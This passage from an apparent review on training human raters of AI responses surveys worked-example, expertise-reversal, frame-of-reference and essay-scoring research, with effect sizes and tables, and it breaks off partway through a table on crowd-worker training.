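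A trainer who uses both correct and incorrect examples has to decide which to show first. According to cognitive load theory, correct examples should come first, so that beginners have a sound method before they look for faults. Supporters of "productive failure", the idea that an unsuccessful attempt prepares people to learn from later teaching, would expect the opposite order to work better. Wesenberg and colleagues tested this with 83 university students learning Vedic mathematics, a system of arithmetic shortcuts. They varied the order of the examples and whether both examples used the same problem. Neither factor made a clear difference to the students' scores.

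The experiment was too small to settle the matter. With about 41 students for each order, it was likely to detect only differences of roughly 0.6 standard deviations or more, which is larger than the average benefit of worked examples. Students who saw the correct example first did report less mental load, and those with less load tended to score higher. But the researchers did not control the load directly, so something else might explain that link.

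Students who saw the erroneous example first judged their own performance more accurately. That could help raters, because a rater who knows when they are unsure can pass the item to a colleague. For most beginners, though, it seems safer to start with correct examples and add explained mistakes once they know the criteria. A few mistaken judgements at that stage might correct any overconfidence.

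### Removing the steps

Psychologists call the gradual removal of worked steps fading. Suppose judging a preference pair has four steps:

1. Find the important differences between the responses.
2. Check any facts that the responses disagree on.
3. Decide which criterion settles the matter.
4. Give the verdict.

In backward fading, the trainer removes the last step first. In forward fading, the trainer removes the first step first.

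| Practice pair | What the trainee does in backward fading | What the trainee does in forward fading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Studies all four steps | Studies all four steps |
| 2 | Step 4 | Step 1 |
| 3 | Steps 3 and 4 | Steps 1 and 2 |
| 4 | Steps 2, 3 and 4 | Steps 1, 2 and 3 |
| 5 | All four steps | All four steps |

The trainer supplies the steps the trainee does not do, so pairs 2, 3 and 4 are completion tasks, which are worked examples with some steps left blank.

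Experiments conflict on whether forward or backward fading works better. Kuldas and colleagues report that Atkinson, Renkl and Merrill found backward fading took learners less time. In a closer study using probability problems, Renkl and other colleagues found that direction mattered little. Students learned the rules they had to supply themselves, such as the rule for multiplying probabilities, whether the blank steps came early or late. Renkl's team concluded that backward fading had no general advantage. Roxana Moreno and colleagues, however, found that beginners learned most from forward fading.

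Kuldas and colleagues suggest that beginners may do better with backward fading and more knowledgeable learners with forward fading. This is hard to reconcile with Moreno's result, since the learners who did best with forward fading were beginners.

A simpler possibility is that each direction gives more practice on different steps. In the table, a trainee with backward fading gives the verdict four times but looks for the important differences only once. Forward fading reverses those counts. If people mainly learn the steps they do themselves, the better direction is the one that gives more practice on the hardest step. That step may have come at different points in Moreno's problems and Renkl's.

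For many preference pairs, the hardest step is probably choosing the criterion that decides between the two responses, and the verdict then follows easily. A trainer could leave that step blank first, instead of following either standard order. The trainee would read the differences and the checked facts, choose the criterion, and then see the verdict. If the probability experiments are a guide, this should teach more about the criteria than repeatedly filling in "A" or "B".

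The benefit of fading also depends on what it replaces. Some critics have argued that worked examples do well in experiments only because the comparison group has to solve problems without help. To address this, the two experiments in *The worked-example effect* added faded examples to a computer tutor that already supported students as they solved problems. In the first, students with the faded examples learned about as much as the others but in less time, and the second confirmed that they learned more efficiently. If a company's trainees already get good feedback, fading might therefore shorten their course without improving their accuracy.

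### From mathematics to rating

Most of this evidence comes from school and university students, and much of it from algebra, geometry or probability. Renkl (2023), in *Using worked examples for ill structured learning content*, argues that studying examples first also helps with less structured skills, such as constructing an argument that addresses both sides of a question. *Better self-explaining backwards or forwards* (2023) reports a less encouraging result outside mathematics. Apprentices who watched videos of someone using a diagnostic strategy learned no more than the control group, although those with more prior knowledge benefited more from prompts to predict the next step. Their task, finding a fault from its symptoms, is arguably closer to a rater's work than algebra is.

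Another weakness is the short delay before testing. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues found only nine experiments on self-explanation in mathematics that tested people again after a week or more. The effect on understanding of concepts fell from 0.33 straight after the lesson to −0.05 later, and the effect on carrying out procedures fell from 0.28 to 0.13. The effect on adapting a procedure to new problems lasted better, falling from 0.46 to 0.32. Lewis and Barron found that people who learned from a demonstration completed a task faster than those who learned by discovery, but the groups' performance did not differ a week later. An evaluator may work for months after onboarding, so a course that only speeds up the first day is worth much less than the immediate results suggest.

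Supervision could also matter. Most of the self-explanation experiments took place in laboratories, where an experimenter was watching and learners had a reason to make an effort. A contractor training alone at home can click through an example in a few seconds or type anything into the explanation box. Requiring an answer before showing the next step might help, but it can't ensure that the contractor thinks about the answer.

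The mathematics problems also had undisputed answers. Both the student and the writer of the worked example can check a solution by putting it back into the equation. The verdict on a preference pair often depends on someone's judgement of how much tone or detail should count. If that judgement is poor, a clear worked example will probably teach it as effectively as it would teach good judgement.

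## Learning experiments on expertise reversal and on judgement without a fixed procedure

Most experiments on worked examples use beginners, but a rater who has done the job for a few months is no longer a beginner. Cognitive load theory predicts expertise reversal, in which explanations that help beginners start to hinder them as they gain expertise. Psychologists have tested this prediction many times, mostly with technical material. Rating is often an ill-structured task, with no fixed procedure and sometimes more than one defensible answer, and psychologists have studied such tasks much less.

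### The same trainees, before and after

Kalyuga (2007), in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, describes an experiment that he, Chandler and Sweller published in 1998. Some trainees learned from electrical wiring diagrams with explanations written onto them, and others from the diagrams alone. They then took one test on how the circuits work and another on finding faults, and rated how hard the material had been to learn from. After everyone had gone through the same intensive training, the researchers compared the two formats again. They chose a narrow kind of task so that people could improve noticeably within a few weeks.

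At first, trainees who had explanations were ahead by 1.67 standard deviations on the first test and 1.89 on fault-finding, so the average trainee with explanations found faults better than about 97% of those without them. The advantage shrank with training and then reversed. By the end, trainees who had only diagrams led by 0.44 standard deviations on the first test and 0.88 on fault-finding, and they found their material easier. The early comparison involved only 17 people, so the exact size of the early advantage is unreliable, but a swing this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

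The same group later ran similar experiments with worked examples, using tasks from the control of electrical equipment. In this table, a positive effect size means that worked examples did better than the alternative:

| What trainees learned | Alternative to worked examples | Effect early on | Effect after more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs for relay circuits | Solving problems | 0.90 | 0.23 |
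| Writing equations for relay circuits | Solving problems | −0.26 | −0.75 |
| Writing equations for relay circuits | Designing circuits, then writing their equations | 0.69 | −0.33 |

Only the last experiment shows a full reversal. In the experiment on programs, the benefit of worked examples mostly disappeared. In the middle experiment, worked examples never helped the trainees, who already knew something about the subject.

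The name "expertise reversal" can mislead, because experts usually still do better than beginners whichever method they use, as the Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* points out. Suppose new raters reach 75% accuracy with explanations and 68% without, while experienced raters reach 86% with them and 89% without. The experienced raters are more accurate in both cases, but they score three percentage points lower with explanations than without.

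### How often the better method changes

Kalyuga reviewed experiments with more than 2,200 students, from primary school to university, in subjects including mathematics, programming, English as a second language and management. Full reversals were less common than partial ones, in which the method made a clear difference only to novices or only to experts. To measure the change, he subtracted the effect for experts from the effect for novices, which gave differences from 0.45 to 2.99. He gives 1.72 as the overall figure, but that is the midpoint of the range, and most of the differences in his table are below it.

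A 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod gives a smaller estimate. According to *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, a commentary for teachers from Learning and the Brain, it covers 60 studies with 176 effect sizes and almost 6,000 people. Learners who knew little did better with more support (d = 0.505), and learners who knew a lot did better with less (d = −0.428). Together these effects span about 0.93, roughly half of Kalyuga's figure but still large enough to matter to a company that gives everyone the same course. If raters behaved like these learners, the average experienced rater given little support would do better than about two thirds of experienced raters given a lot. The effect was strongest in higher education and smaller in languages and humanities, which are arguably closer to most rating than engineering is.

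Trainers have to decide whether trainees should try a problem before or after seeing a worked example. In an experiment included in Kalyuga's review, Jana Reisslein and colleagues tested this in 2006 with engineering students learning to analyse circuits. Students who knew little did better when the example came first (0.33), as in the experiment by van Gog and colleagues, but those who knew more did better when the problem came first (−0.37). Judging an item and then seeing the verdict may therefore be a reasonable way to train someone who has rated before.

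Reisslein also tested the speed of fading. Students who knew little learned more when the worked steps disappeared slowly, one for every two examples, and more knowledgeable students learned more when the steps disappeared faster or were absent from the start. But for the students who knew little, slow fading had a bigger advantage over fast fading (1.30) than over no worked steps (0.51). Load theory predicts the opposite, so the speed of fading probably isn't the whole explanation.

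Another experiment, by Alexander Yeung and colleagues, tested where to put definitions of hard words in a text. Fifth-grade pupils understood the text better when the definitions appeared directly above the words, while university students understood it better with a glossary at the end. Experienced raters might likewise prefer a screen that hides the rules until they need them.

This evidence varies in quality. In the wiring experiment, the researchers trained people and found that the better method changed as those people became more skilled. Many other studies compared different people, and some assumed that older students knew more. University students differ from ten-year-olds in much more than vocabulary, so the glossary result could have other causes.

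### Adjusting the help to the learner

If the best amount of help depends on what a trainee knows, the trainer has to keep checking what they know. Full tests take too long to repeat every few minutes, so Kalyuga and Sweller developed shorter ones. In a first-step test, students see a problem briefly and write only the first step they would take. Given (3x − 5)/2 = 5, a beginner might write 3x − 5 = 10, while a more practised student might go straight to x = 5. Skipping steps suggests that the student already has a schema for the whole procedure. The short tests took as little as a fifth of the time of ordinary tests, and scores on the two correlated at up to 0.92.

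A first-step test is harder to mark when a task has several good starting points. Kalyuga's alternative shows people possible steps and asks them to decide quickly whether each is right. In physics and mathematics, scores on this test correlated at 0.71 and 0.75 with the researchers' observations of the same students solving full problems. A version for raters might show the pair about the Moon's phases for half a minute, then the statement "The word limit decides this pair." A trainee who accepts the statement hasn't grasped that accuracy comes first. A company would need to check whether such answers predict accuracy on gold items.

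Kalyuga and Sweller built their first-step test into an algebra tutorial for high-school students. The first result determined how many worked steps the program showed. After each stage, students took another short test, then either moved on to examples with fewer worked steps or repeated the stage. Students in the comparison group did either the stages a partner in the adaptive group had needed or the whole set of tasks. The adaptive group improved more (0.46). In a later study, the program also took account of how difficult students found the tasks, and the advantage was 0.55.

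The evidence is less clear on who should choose the tasks. In a study of air traffic control training, personalised selection worked better than a fixed sequence (0.58), and trainees did as well choosing their own tasks as when the program chose. But Kalyuga notes that research on letting learners control instruction has more often found harm than benefit. He suggests leaving the choice to people who already know enough to make it.

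Short tests are particularly risky in rating because a rater can answer quickly out of a bad habit, such as always picking the longer response. The test therefore needs pairs in which the longer response is worse. Otherwise, the program will remove help from the raters who need it.

### Tasks without a fixed procedure

Kalyuga acknowledged that most of the research had used well-defined technical subjects. In algebra, a student who has learned a procedure can apply it to the next equation of the same type, so another worked solution adds nothing. A lawyer who has learned the rules on gifts still has to decide whether a particular handover was a gift or a loan. The lawyer's task is closer to what raters do when they apply a written rule to a new response.

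*Learning law* (Nievelstein, 2009) describes an experiment on this kind of reasoning with 75 first-year and 36 third-year law students in the Netherlands. The first-years had not yet started private law, while the third-years had completed several courses in it. All the students worked on two cases about property ownership. About half studied a worked example of each case, with an argument that went from the relevant facts through the applicable rules and their exceptions to a conclusion. The others wrote the argument themselves. Some students in each group also saw a list of the general steps in a legal argument. Everyone then solved a new case and could consult the full Dutch civil code.

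In both year groups, the students who had studied worked examples did better on the new case. Nievelstein, van Gog and colleagues (2013), in *The worked example and expertise reversal effect in less structured tasks*, found no sign of expertise reversal, although the third-years knew significantly more at the start. They suggest that less structured tasks take longer to master, so examples stay useful for longer. Only 18 third-years studied worked examples and 18 did not, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in how much the examples helped each year group. But a reversal as strong as the one with wiring diagrams looks unlikely.

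The third-years may not have been advanced enough to show a reversal. When Nievelstein interviewed 24 students from each year, 30% of the first-years and 89% of the third-years reported difficulty using legal codes and other sources. Among the third-years, 94% also said they had trouble with the exact meaning of legal concepts.

In an earlier experiment in the same thesis, first-year students practised on cases with either the complete civil code or a short version that contained only the relevant articles. On a later case, when everyone had the complete code, those who had practised with the short version averaged 23 out of 100 and the others 13. Students who were given definitions of legal terms learned them much better but did not do clearly better on the case. These results are a reason to start raters with only the rules that a practice item needs, and not to treat a quiz on definitions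 as evidence of good judgement. Even the better group's score was very low, so neither kind of help came close to making these students competent.

Studies of clinical reasoning provide weaker evidence of a similar pattern. Montpetit-Tourangeau, Dyer and colleagues (2017), in *Fostering clinical reasoning in physiotherapy*, taught 61 second-year students to choose electrical currents for treating patients with weak muscles or poor control of movement. They classed 29 students as advanced, based on a score of at least 60% on a test and more than a month of relevant experience, and the other 32 as novices. Everyone studied three worked examples. After each one, half the students studied a finished concept map, a diagram of ideas joined by labelled links. The others got the ideas without the links and had to work out how they were connected. All the students could return to the material for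 three weeks, and they took tests on the first day and about four weeks later.

Over the two tests, students who completed the map averaged 78% on new cases that needed a familiar solution, compared with 70% for those who studied a finished one. On cases that needed a different solution, they averaged 59% and 48% respectively. The researchers found no sign that these benefits depended on whether students were novices or advanced. Advanced students did learn the underlying principles better from the finished map (77% against 67%), while novices learned them equally well from either. Expertise reversal would predict instead that novices gain most from the finished map.

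This experiment cannot show whether advanced students still needed worked examples, because it had no group without them. The researchers also note that the two groups were not far apart in expertise. By the final test, novices had nearly caught up on familiar types of case, scoring 84% against the advanced students' 87%.

The advantage of completing a map may depend on having enough time. In an earlier experiment with 91 novices, Dyer, Hudon and colleagues (2015), in *Example-based learning*, found no benefit when students had only about 15 minutes per topic. The students who did best on new cases had explained the examples to themselves. A trainer could adapt the completion exercise by giving raters a rubric's criteria and asking them to draw links showing which criteria outrank others, as long as the session allows time to correct the maps.

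Reversal does sometimes occur in less structured work. The Chartered College of Teaching article describes an experiment in which people read extracts from Shakespeare with or without a modern translation and notes beside each line. The notes helped novices, but people who knew Shakespeare well did better without them. The experts couldn't help checking the notes against their own interpretations. In another study, psychology students kept journals about what they were learning. Writing prompts helped early in the term but made no difference later, when students who still had them put in less effort. Removing the prompts gradually, according to each student's progress, worked better than keeping them.

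The best explanation for these mixed results is probably that reversal depends on how completely someone has mastered the task. Readers who know Shakespeare well already have an interpretation, which the notes can interfere with. A third-year law student facing a new case often has no settled answer, so they can still learn from a good argument. If this explanation is right, experienced raters might no longer need explanations of routine pairs but still learn from an explanation of a case on the border between medical information and medical advice.

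### Knowing the subject and knowing the rubric

AI companies often hire evaluators for their professional knowledge, but their profession is a poor guide to how much help they need. In this research, expertise means skill at one narrow kind of task. Kalyuga says that a preschool child can be an expert at folding paper by that definition. A physician who has practised for 20 years may still be a beginner at using the rubric.

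Suppose someone who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot about taking ibuprofen. The rubric gives two points for warning about bleeding and two for telling the user to check with a pharmacist or doctor, and takes off one for unexplained jargon. The chatbot replies, "Avoid this, as NSAIDs raise the risk of haemorrhage with anticoagulants." A physician might give this full marks because the advice is sound, but under the rubric it earns one point out of four. A rater who knows the rubric but no medicine would notice the jargon and the missing referral, but might not know whether the warning is true.

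A single test of overall accuracy would not distinguish these two people. Suppose the physician gets the medicine right 95% of the time and applies the rubric correctly 60% of the time, and the experienced rater has the reverse scores. If a judgement is correct only when both parts are, and mistakes on the two parts are independent, each judges 57% of items correctly. Training that raised the physician's rubric score to 90% would raise their accuracy to about 86%, while perfecting their medical knowledge would raise it only to 60%.

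The company therefore needs to measure the two kinds of knowledge separately. One short test could check whether raters can tell which medical claims are true, without mentioning the rubric. In another, raters could be given the medical facts and asked for a score, so that nobody fails for lack of medical knowledge. The physician would then get worked examples that explain the scoring and leave out the pharmacology. The experienced rater would get explanations of the pharmacology, if they know enough to follow them. In one study in Kalyuga's review, students who lacked the basic concepts of a subject couldn't use the help they received.

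Some raters will be new to both the rubric and medicine. Tracey Clarke, Paul Ayres and Sweller studied a similar problem in 2005 by teaching mathematics with spreadsheets. Students who were new to spreadsheets learned more mathematics if they learned the software first, while those who already knew it did better learning both together. The study had only 8 students in one group and 12 in the other, but the idea is easy to apply. A newcomer could learn the rubric on everyday questions before using it on medical ones, while a physician could start with medical cases.

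Professional knowledge can also make a rubric harder to learn. Law students have to replace the everyday meaning of words such as "owner" with a legal one, and a physician may have to do something similar with "harm" or "severe". Experts may also pay less attention to detail. *Educational Implications of Expertise Reversal Effects in Learning and Performance* (2012) mentions studies in which medical students sometimes remembered specific cases better than experienced practitioners did. One common explanation is that experts store a case as a diagnosis rather than a list of findings. That works well in a clinic, but a rater using a rubric that awards points line by line needs the individual findings.

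A physician may also depart from the rubric because they understand it and think it is wrong. More worked examples won't settle that disagreement, and the physician may be right. A trainer can tell disagreement from misunderstanding by asking separately for the score the rubric requires and the score the physician thinks the response deserves.

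## Trials of training for essay, speech and performance raters

Testing organisations were training people to apply rubrics long before AI companies were. They hire raters by the hundred, teach them a scale, and check them against gold items hidden among the day's essays, much as AI companies do now. ETS, which runs the TOEFL test of English, warned in 2010 that "content knowledge alone is not sufficient" and that raters also need training in the procedures for the particular test. Similarly, a physician who rates a chatbot's medical answers needs to know the rubric as well as medicine.

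Psychologists have run similar experiments with people who rate job performance. All these experiments are the closest older evidence on training people to evaluate AI, because the trainees learn to judge other people's work instead of solving equations.

### Frame-of-reference training

In the 1970s, rater training mostly warned people about bad habits such as leniency (scoring everyone too high) and halo (letting one strong or weak quality affect all the other scores), as Raczynski (2014) recounts in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training on Rater Accuracy*. The warnings changed how people rated. But when Bernardin and Pence checked accuracy in 1980, with 72 students who rated college instructors, the students who had heard the warnings were less accurate than those who had no training.

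Raters who are warned about halo learn to be suspicious of equal scores. But some essays deserve a 4 for both ideas and grammar, and a rater who lowers one score to avoid the pattern has made a mistake. AI raters who are told not to favour long responses may likewise start marking down long responses that are better.

Frame-of-reference training tries to give all raters the same idea of what each score means. A typical session has five steps:

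1. The trainer defines each quality that the trainees will rate and goes through the scale.
2. The trainer shows examples at different levels and explains what puts them there.
3. The trainees rate a practice example on their own.
4. They compare their ratings with the experts' scores.
5. The group discusses the differences, and the trainer explains the experts' reasons.

In 1984, Elaine Pulakos randomly assigned 108 students to frame-of-reference training, warnings about errors, both, or neither. Each course took 75 minutes. The students then rated videos of managers talking to employees, and Pulakos compared their ratings with those of experts. Students who had only frame-of-reference training were the most accurate, and those who had only the warnings were the least accurate. She kept the weaker students in the comparison, so the difference reflects what the courses taught.

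*Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) combined 29 studies and found that frame-of-reference training had a large positive effect on accuracy. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) confirmed the benefit with more than four times as many studies, but the size of the benefit depended on how researchers measured accuracy. One of the largest improvements was in Borman's differential accuracy, which reflects how closely a rater's scores rise and fall with experts' scores from one performer to the next.

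A rater can do well on that measure and still get every score wrong. If experts give four essays 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a rater gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the two sets of scores correlate perfectly. This rater would be fine for preference pairs, where only the order matters. But if a company blocks any response that scores 4 or more for harm, the same rater would let through a response that deserved a 4.

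### Which part of the training helps

Maniar's *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity* randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training and had them assess trainees' suturing and knot-tying. The training had no significant effect. The surgeons may already have agreed on what a good knot looks like, leaving little for the course to teach, but a trial of this size could also miss a modest benefit.

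The training combines explanation, practice and feedback, so a trial of the whole course can't show which part helps. *Rater training* (McCusker and Hauenstein, 2017) separated these parts and used a stricter control group than earlier studies. Making practice ratings improved accuracy, and feedback on those ratings improved it further. Teaching raters about standards made them agree with each other more but did not add to their accuracy.

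That result fits poorly with the advice to start beginners on worked examples. However, *Rater Expertise in a Second Language Speaking Assessment* (Davis, 2014) suggests that examples can help a lot on their own. In the study, 20 experienced English teachers scored recorded answers from the TOEFL speaking test. In the first session they had no rubric, only some already scored answers to guide them, yet their consistency and severity were typical of working raters. After they saw the rubric, went through examples with explanations, and practised with feedback, they agreed more with each other and with the reference scores.

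Davis had no untrained comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from scoring 100 answers in the first session. The teachers also had years of practice judging learners' English, and novices might learn much less from unexplained examples. Still, the better raters went back to the examples more often and took longer to decide. This might be why they were better, or they might have been more careful people. Keeping a few scored examples within reach takes very little effort.

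Gorman and Rentsch (2009), in *Evaluating Frame-of-Reference Rater Training Effectiveness Using Performance Schema Accuracy*, found that after frame-of-reference training, trainees' schemas of good and bad performance were closer to the experts' than a control group's were. This closeness helped predict rating accuracy, even after the researchers controlled for what trainees could state about the subject. This is another reason not to rely on a quiz about the guidelines.

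### Training alone or in a group

Group discussion is hard to arrange because everyone has to be free at the same time. Raczynski tested whether it is worth the effort, using a practice writing test for tenth-grade students in Georgia. He randomly assigned 66 raters to six groups of 11. All of them studied the same scored essays, with notes explaining the scores, then practised on ten more. Three groups discussed the essays with a trainer. Raters in the other three worked at their own pace and met individually with a trainer twice.

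The 62 raters who finished all scored the same 50 essays from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Raczynski counted a score as accurate only if it matched the experts' score exactly. His statistical model gives these rates for a typical rater:

| Quality | Trained alone | Trained in a group |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 71% | 71% |
| Organisation | 76% | 76% |
| Style | 73% | 74% |
| Conventions (grammar, usage and punctuation) | 71% | 75% |

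The gap for conventions was barely statistically significant, but not in a better-fitting model that accounted for how hard each essay was to score. Most raters who trained alone finished in six hours, while the groups took nine.

Raczynski's conclusion that the two methods were equally effective is a little too strong. By his own calculation, the trial had a 66% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, but only a 20% chance of detecting one of 0.2. All the raters had worked on at least one earlier scoring project, so the result may not hold for beginners, who might have more to learn from other people's questions. Because everyone had some training, the trial can't show how much either method helped compared with no training. Still, a company with experienced raters would probably gain more from saving three hours per rater than from a benefit too small for this trial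 to detect.

The difficulty of the essay affected raters' accuracy more than the training method did. When all four experts had independently given an essay the same score for ideas, a rater who had trained alone matched it about 79% of the time. When one expert had disagreed, the figure fell to 63%. Only about a quarter to a third of the training essays had caused disagreement among the experts, and Raczynski suggests that including more essays of this kind might help.

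He also left out every essay on which the experts were evenly split. Such essays have no clear correct score, so leaving them out of a test is sensible, but it makes the test easier than the job. A company that tests its raters only on undisputed gold items will likewise overestimate their accuracy on ordinary work.

### Teaching raters or finding them

Attali (2016), in *A comparison of newly-trained and experienced raters on a standardized writing assessment*, tried a much shorter course. People with little or no experience scored 20 essays and saw the correct score immediately after each one. The same 20 essays served as the qualifying test. The 14 trainees who passed then scored other essays, and Attali compared them with 16 raters with extensive experience of the task. The two groups' scores had similar averages and reliability, and were similarly related to other measures of the writers'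 ability.

*Systems and methods for computer-based training of crowd-sourced raters*, a patent document about the method, gives more detail on what is evidently the same experiment. The trainees came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online piecework, and took 32 minutes on average. There were 48 of them, so only 29% passed. This table gives the median correlation between a rater's scores and four other measures:

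| Measure | New raters who passed | Experienced raters |
|---|---|---|
| True score of the essay | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| True score of the same writer's other essay | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| The writer's score on a verbal test | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Number of words in the essay | 0.51 | 0.61 |

The experienced raters did clearly better on the essay's true score, although the comparison favoured them slightly because their own ratings went into that score. More surprisingly, the new raters' scores depended less on essay length than the experienced raters' did (last row), even though length is an easy shortcut for a beginner.

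These results don't show that half an hour of practice made beginners into good raters, because the test may have selected recruits who were already accurate. Suppose the session taught the 48 recruits nothing, and their accuracy averaged 60% with a standard deviation of 10 points. A perfect test would pick the best 14, who would average about 72%. A test of 20 essays is far from perfect, but even if its scores correlated at only 0.6 with the recruits' real accuracy, the 14 who passed would average about 67%.

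To find out what the practice taught, a researcher would have to randomly assign recruits to sessions with or without feedback and then test all of them on new essays, including those who would have failed. The answer would help a company decide how to improve its process. It should test more people if most of the benefit comes from selection, or give the people who failed another session if most of it comes from practice. A company that only wants good raters may not care about the answer, since the 48 sessions took about 26 hours in total, or less than two hours for each rater who passed.

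### What a qualifying test predicts

*Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022), the largest study of these questions, used real scoring records from 1,329 raters who scored short written answers for school tests in the United States in 2017. The raters had learned the rubric, studied scored examples and practised with feedback. To qualify, they had to match the expert score on at least seven of the ten answers in either of two sets. A score two points off on the three-point scale meant failing that set.

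Once the raters started work, about 5% of the answers they saw were gold items, which experts had also scored and which looked like any other answer. The average difference between the raters' 644,670 scores on these items and the experts' scores was about 0.16 points.

Raters who scored higher on the qualifying test were slightly more accurate at work. A test score ten percentage points higher went with a reduction in average error of less than 0.01 points. Raters who had made a two-point mistake while qualifying had an average error about 0.02 points larger than similar raters who had not. Scoring experience, level of education and whether raters currently taught made no clear difference.

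All the raters had a four-year degree and had passed an interview and the test, so these results don't mean that a company can hire anyone. The study compares people with bachelor's degrees and people with doctorates, and cannot show how people without degrees would have done. Excluding those who failed also makes the test look less useful than it is, just as height seems to matter less in basketball if you look only at professional players.

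A ten-item test is also easy to pass by luck. If we ignore the rule about two-point mistakes, a rater who is right 60% of the time has a 38% chance of getting at least seven out of ten, and a 62% chance of doing so at least once in two attempts. A rater who is right 80% of the time has about a 99% chance of passing within two attempts. The test therefore accepts nearly all good raters but also most mediocre ones. A longer test would separate them better but would need more gold items.

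Differences between raters accounted for only about 3% of the variation in accuracy, while differences between the answers accounted for 22%. Most of the rest was unexplained. Training, testing and supervision may already have removed most of the differences between raters, or the raters may have been similar to begin with. Either way, a manager of a workforce like this one would probably gain more from finding out which answers cause mistakes and training raters on them than from hiring people with better CVs.

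The programme trained its remote raters with scripted videos, and they were about as accurate as the on-site raters. This is consistent with *Evaluating the relative effectiveness of online and face-to-face training* (Knoch and colleagues, 2018), a paper on new writing raters that the 2022 study cites as evidence that online training works as well as training in person.

### After the raters start work

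Raters usually get much less feedback after training ends, because someone has to write it. Attali (2020), in *Effect of Immediate Elaborated Feedback on Rater Accuracy*, proposed getting it from the raters themselves. The system picks some responses, collects scores and explanations from a group of raters as part of their normal work, and summarises them. When other raters score the same responses, they see the summary immediately afterwards.

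He tested such feedback in two experiments with newly trained raters. Some got immediate feedback on about a quarter of the responses, and others got none. The feedback made raters more accurate. A structured form listing a response's strengths and weaknesses worked at least as well as a written explanation. These experiments are better evidence for teaching than the 2016 study, because the comparison group had also just finished training.

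The method could also spread any mistake shared by most of the raters who supply the feedback, so a company using it should have trusted judges check a sample of the summaries.

Raters seem to want this kind of help. In interviews for *Examining the Perceived Effectiveness of Rater Feedback* (Wendler, Leusner and colleagues, 2019), 36 ETS raters said that feedback should be immediate and brief and should explain why a score was wrong. Less experienced raters wanted it more often. These views match the results of the experiments, though people's opinions about how they learn are not always reliable.

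Experience alone has less consistent effects. The teachers in Davis's study improved only a little over three further sessions. The 2022 study found no overall change in accuracy over the days of scoring, although individual raters varied a good deal. But *The Impact of Operational Scoring Experience and Additional Mentored Training* (Choi and Wolfe, 2020) followed new essay raters and found that, on average, they became more accurate with experience. Beginners probably have more room to improve than experienced teachers.

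Choi and Wolfe also found that an extra training session with a mentor raised accuracy by about 6% on calibration essays, which raters must score well enough before they can start work. The effect was smaller on monitoring essays, the gold items mixed into the work. They attributed the difference to the calibration test, which kept weaker raters out.

An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose that, without extra training, 70 out of 100 raters are 80% accurate and the other 30 are 55% accurate. Their average on the calibration essays is 72.5%. The test stops the weaker 30 from working, so accuracy on the monitoring essays is 80%. If a mentor brings those 30 up to 80%, the calibration average rises by 7.5 points, but accuracy on the monitoring essays stays at 80%. The company now has 100 usable raters instead of 70, but a manager who looked only at the monitoring essays would think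 the training had done nothing.

Progress during training may not be steady either. *How do raters learn to rate?* (2022) followed 30 novices, in three groups, through a semester-long course for raters of an English placement test. Over four rounds of scoring, all three groups went through three stages, which the researchers liken to a U-shaped learning curve, where performance gets worse before it recovers. Children learning the past tense do something similar when they first say "went", then "goed" once they have noticed the rule, and later "went" again.

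A rater might likewise start with a fair overall impression, do worse while applying each criterion separately, and recover as the criteria become familiar. If so, a company that tests trainees only once, halfway through training, could reject people who are about to improve. But the study measured agreement, consistency and severity, not accuracy against gold items. Its sample of 30 people on one course is also too small to show that most raters learn this way.

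### When a model wrote the text

Essay raters usually score many answers to the same question, and the new raters in Attali's 2016 experiment trained and worked on a single essay topic. Someone who rates AI outputs may see a question about tax, then a poem, then a broken computer program. A scored essay is a good guide to other essays on the same topic, but no collection of examples can cover everything people ask a chatbot. Similar training will therefore probably help AI raters less, unless the examples teach them something that applies across topics, such as how to weigh a false claim against a missed instruction.

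Weak student essays often have poor spelling and grammar, so a rater who knows little about the topic can still score many of them correctly. But a language model can be wrong even when its spelling and grammar are flawless. Frame-of-reference examples for people rating AI responses should therefore include polished responses with low scores, like the charming one that gets the Moon's phases wrong, and plain responses with high scores.

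Essay raters don't usually have to check facts, either. None of the four qualities in the Georgia test concerned whether the student's claims were true. AI raters often have to check claims, and a shared understanding of the scale won't help them if they lack the knowledge or time to do so.

It is not clear whether fluent text is harder to score in other ways. In the 2022 study, raters made larger errors on answers with more varied sentences, more sophisticated vocabulary and closer links between ideas. They made smaller errors on answers with correct capitalization and precise wording. Text from a good model tends to have all of these features, so the study doesn't show whether raters would make larger or smaller errors on it overall.

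In most of these trials, people scored one piece of work at a time, while many AI raters compare two. Davis expected comparison to be easier, and asked raters whether two spoken answers deserved the same score. The raters were worse at telling the answers apart than when they scored each one separately, and many found it hard to remember the first answer while judging the second. This should be less of a problem with written responses, because both can stay on the screen. It could be a serious problem for people who compare voice assistants' spoken replies, and they might do better to score each reply as they hear it.

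Gold items probably also go out of date faster. Next year's tenth-graders will make much the same mistakes as this year's, but a new version of a model may make different ones. Raters could then keep passing a test built from the old model's responses while missing the faults that matter in the new model's.

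## Trials of training for crowd workers and preference labelers

Trainee essay raters usually stay for days or weeks, so a testing organisation can spend hours teaching them. Crowd workers on websites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk may do a task only once and can leave at any time, so a course for them has to be short and must not drive them away. Researchers have tested several such courses, mostly on tasks other than comparing chatbot answers.

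### Five ways to train web searchers

The fullest comparison comes from Doroudi, Kamar and colleagues, in *Toward a Learning Science for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks* (2016). They paid people to answer questions that usually take several web searches, and to write down each step. The researchers assigned 1,872 workers in rotation to five groups. One group went straight to the five test questions, while the others did two training tasks first:

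| Training | Accuracy per test question | Average training cost per worker | Reached the test | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | $0 | 53% | 38% |
| Solved two extra questions | 54% | $2.43 | 25% | 19% |
| Solved two extra questions and saw an expert's solution after each | 51% | $2.44 | 26% | 19% |
| Checked other workers' solutions to two questions | 55% | $1.00 | 44% | 29% |
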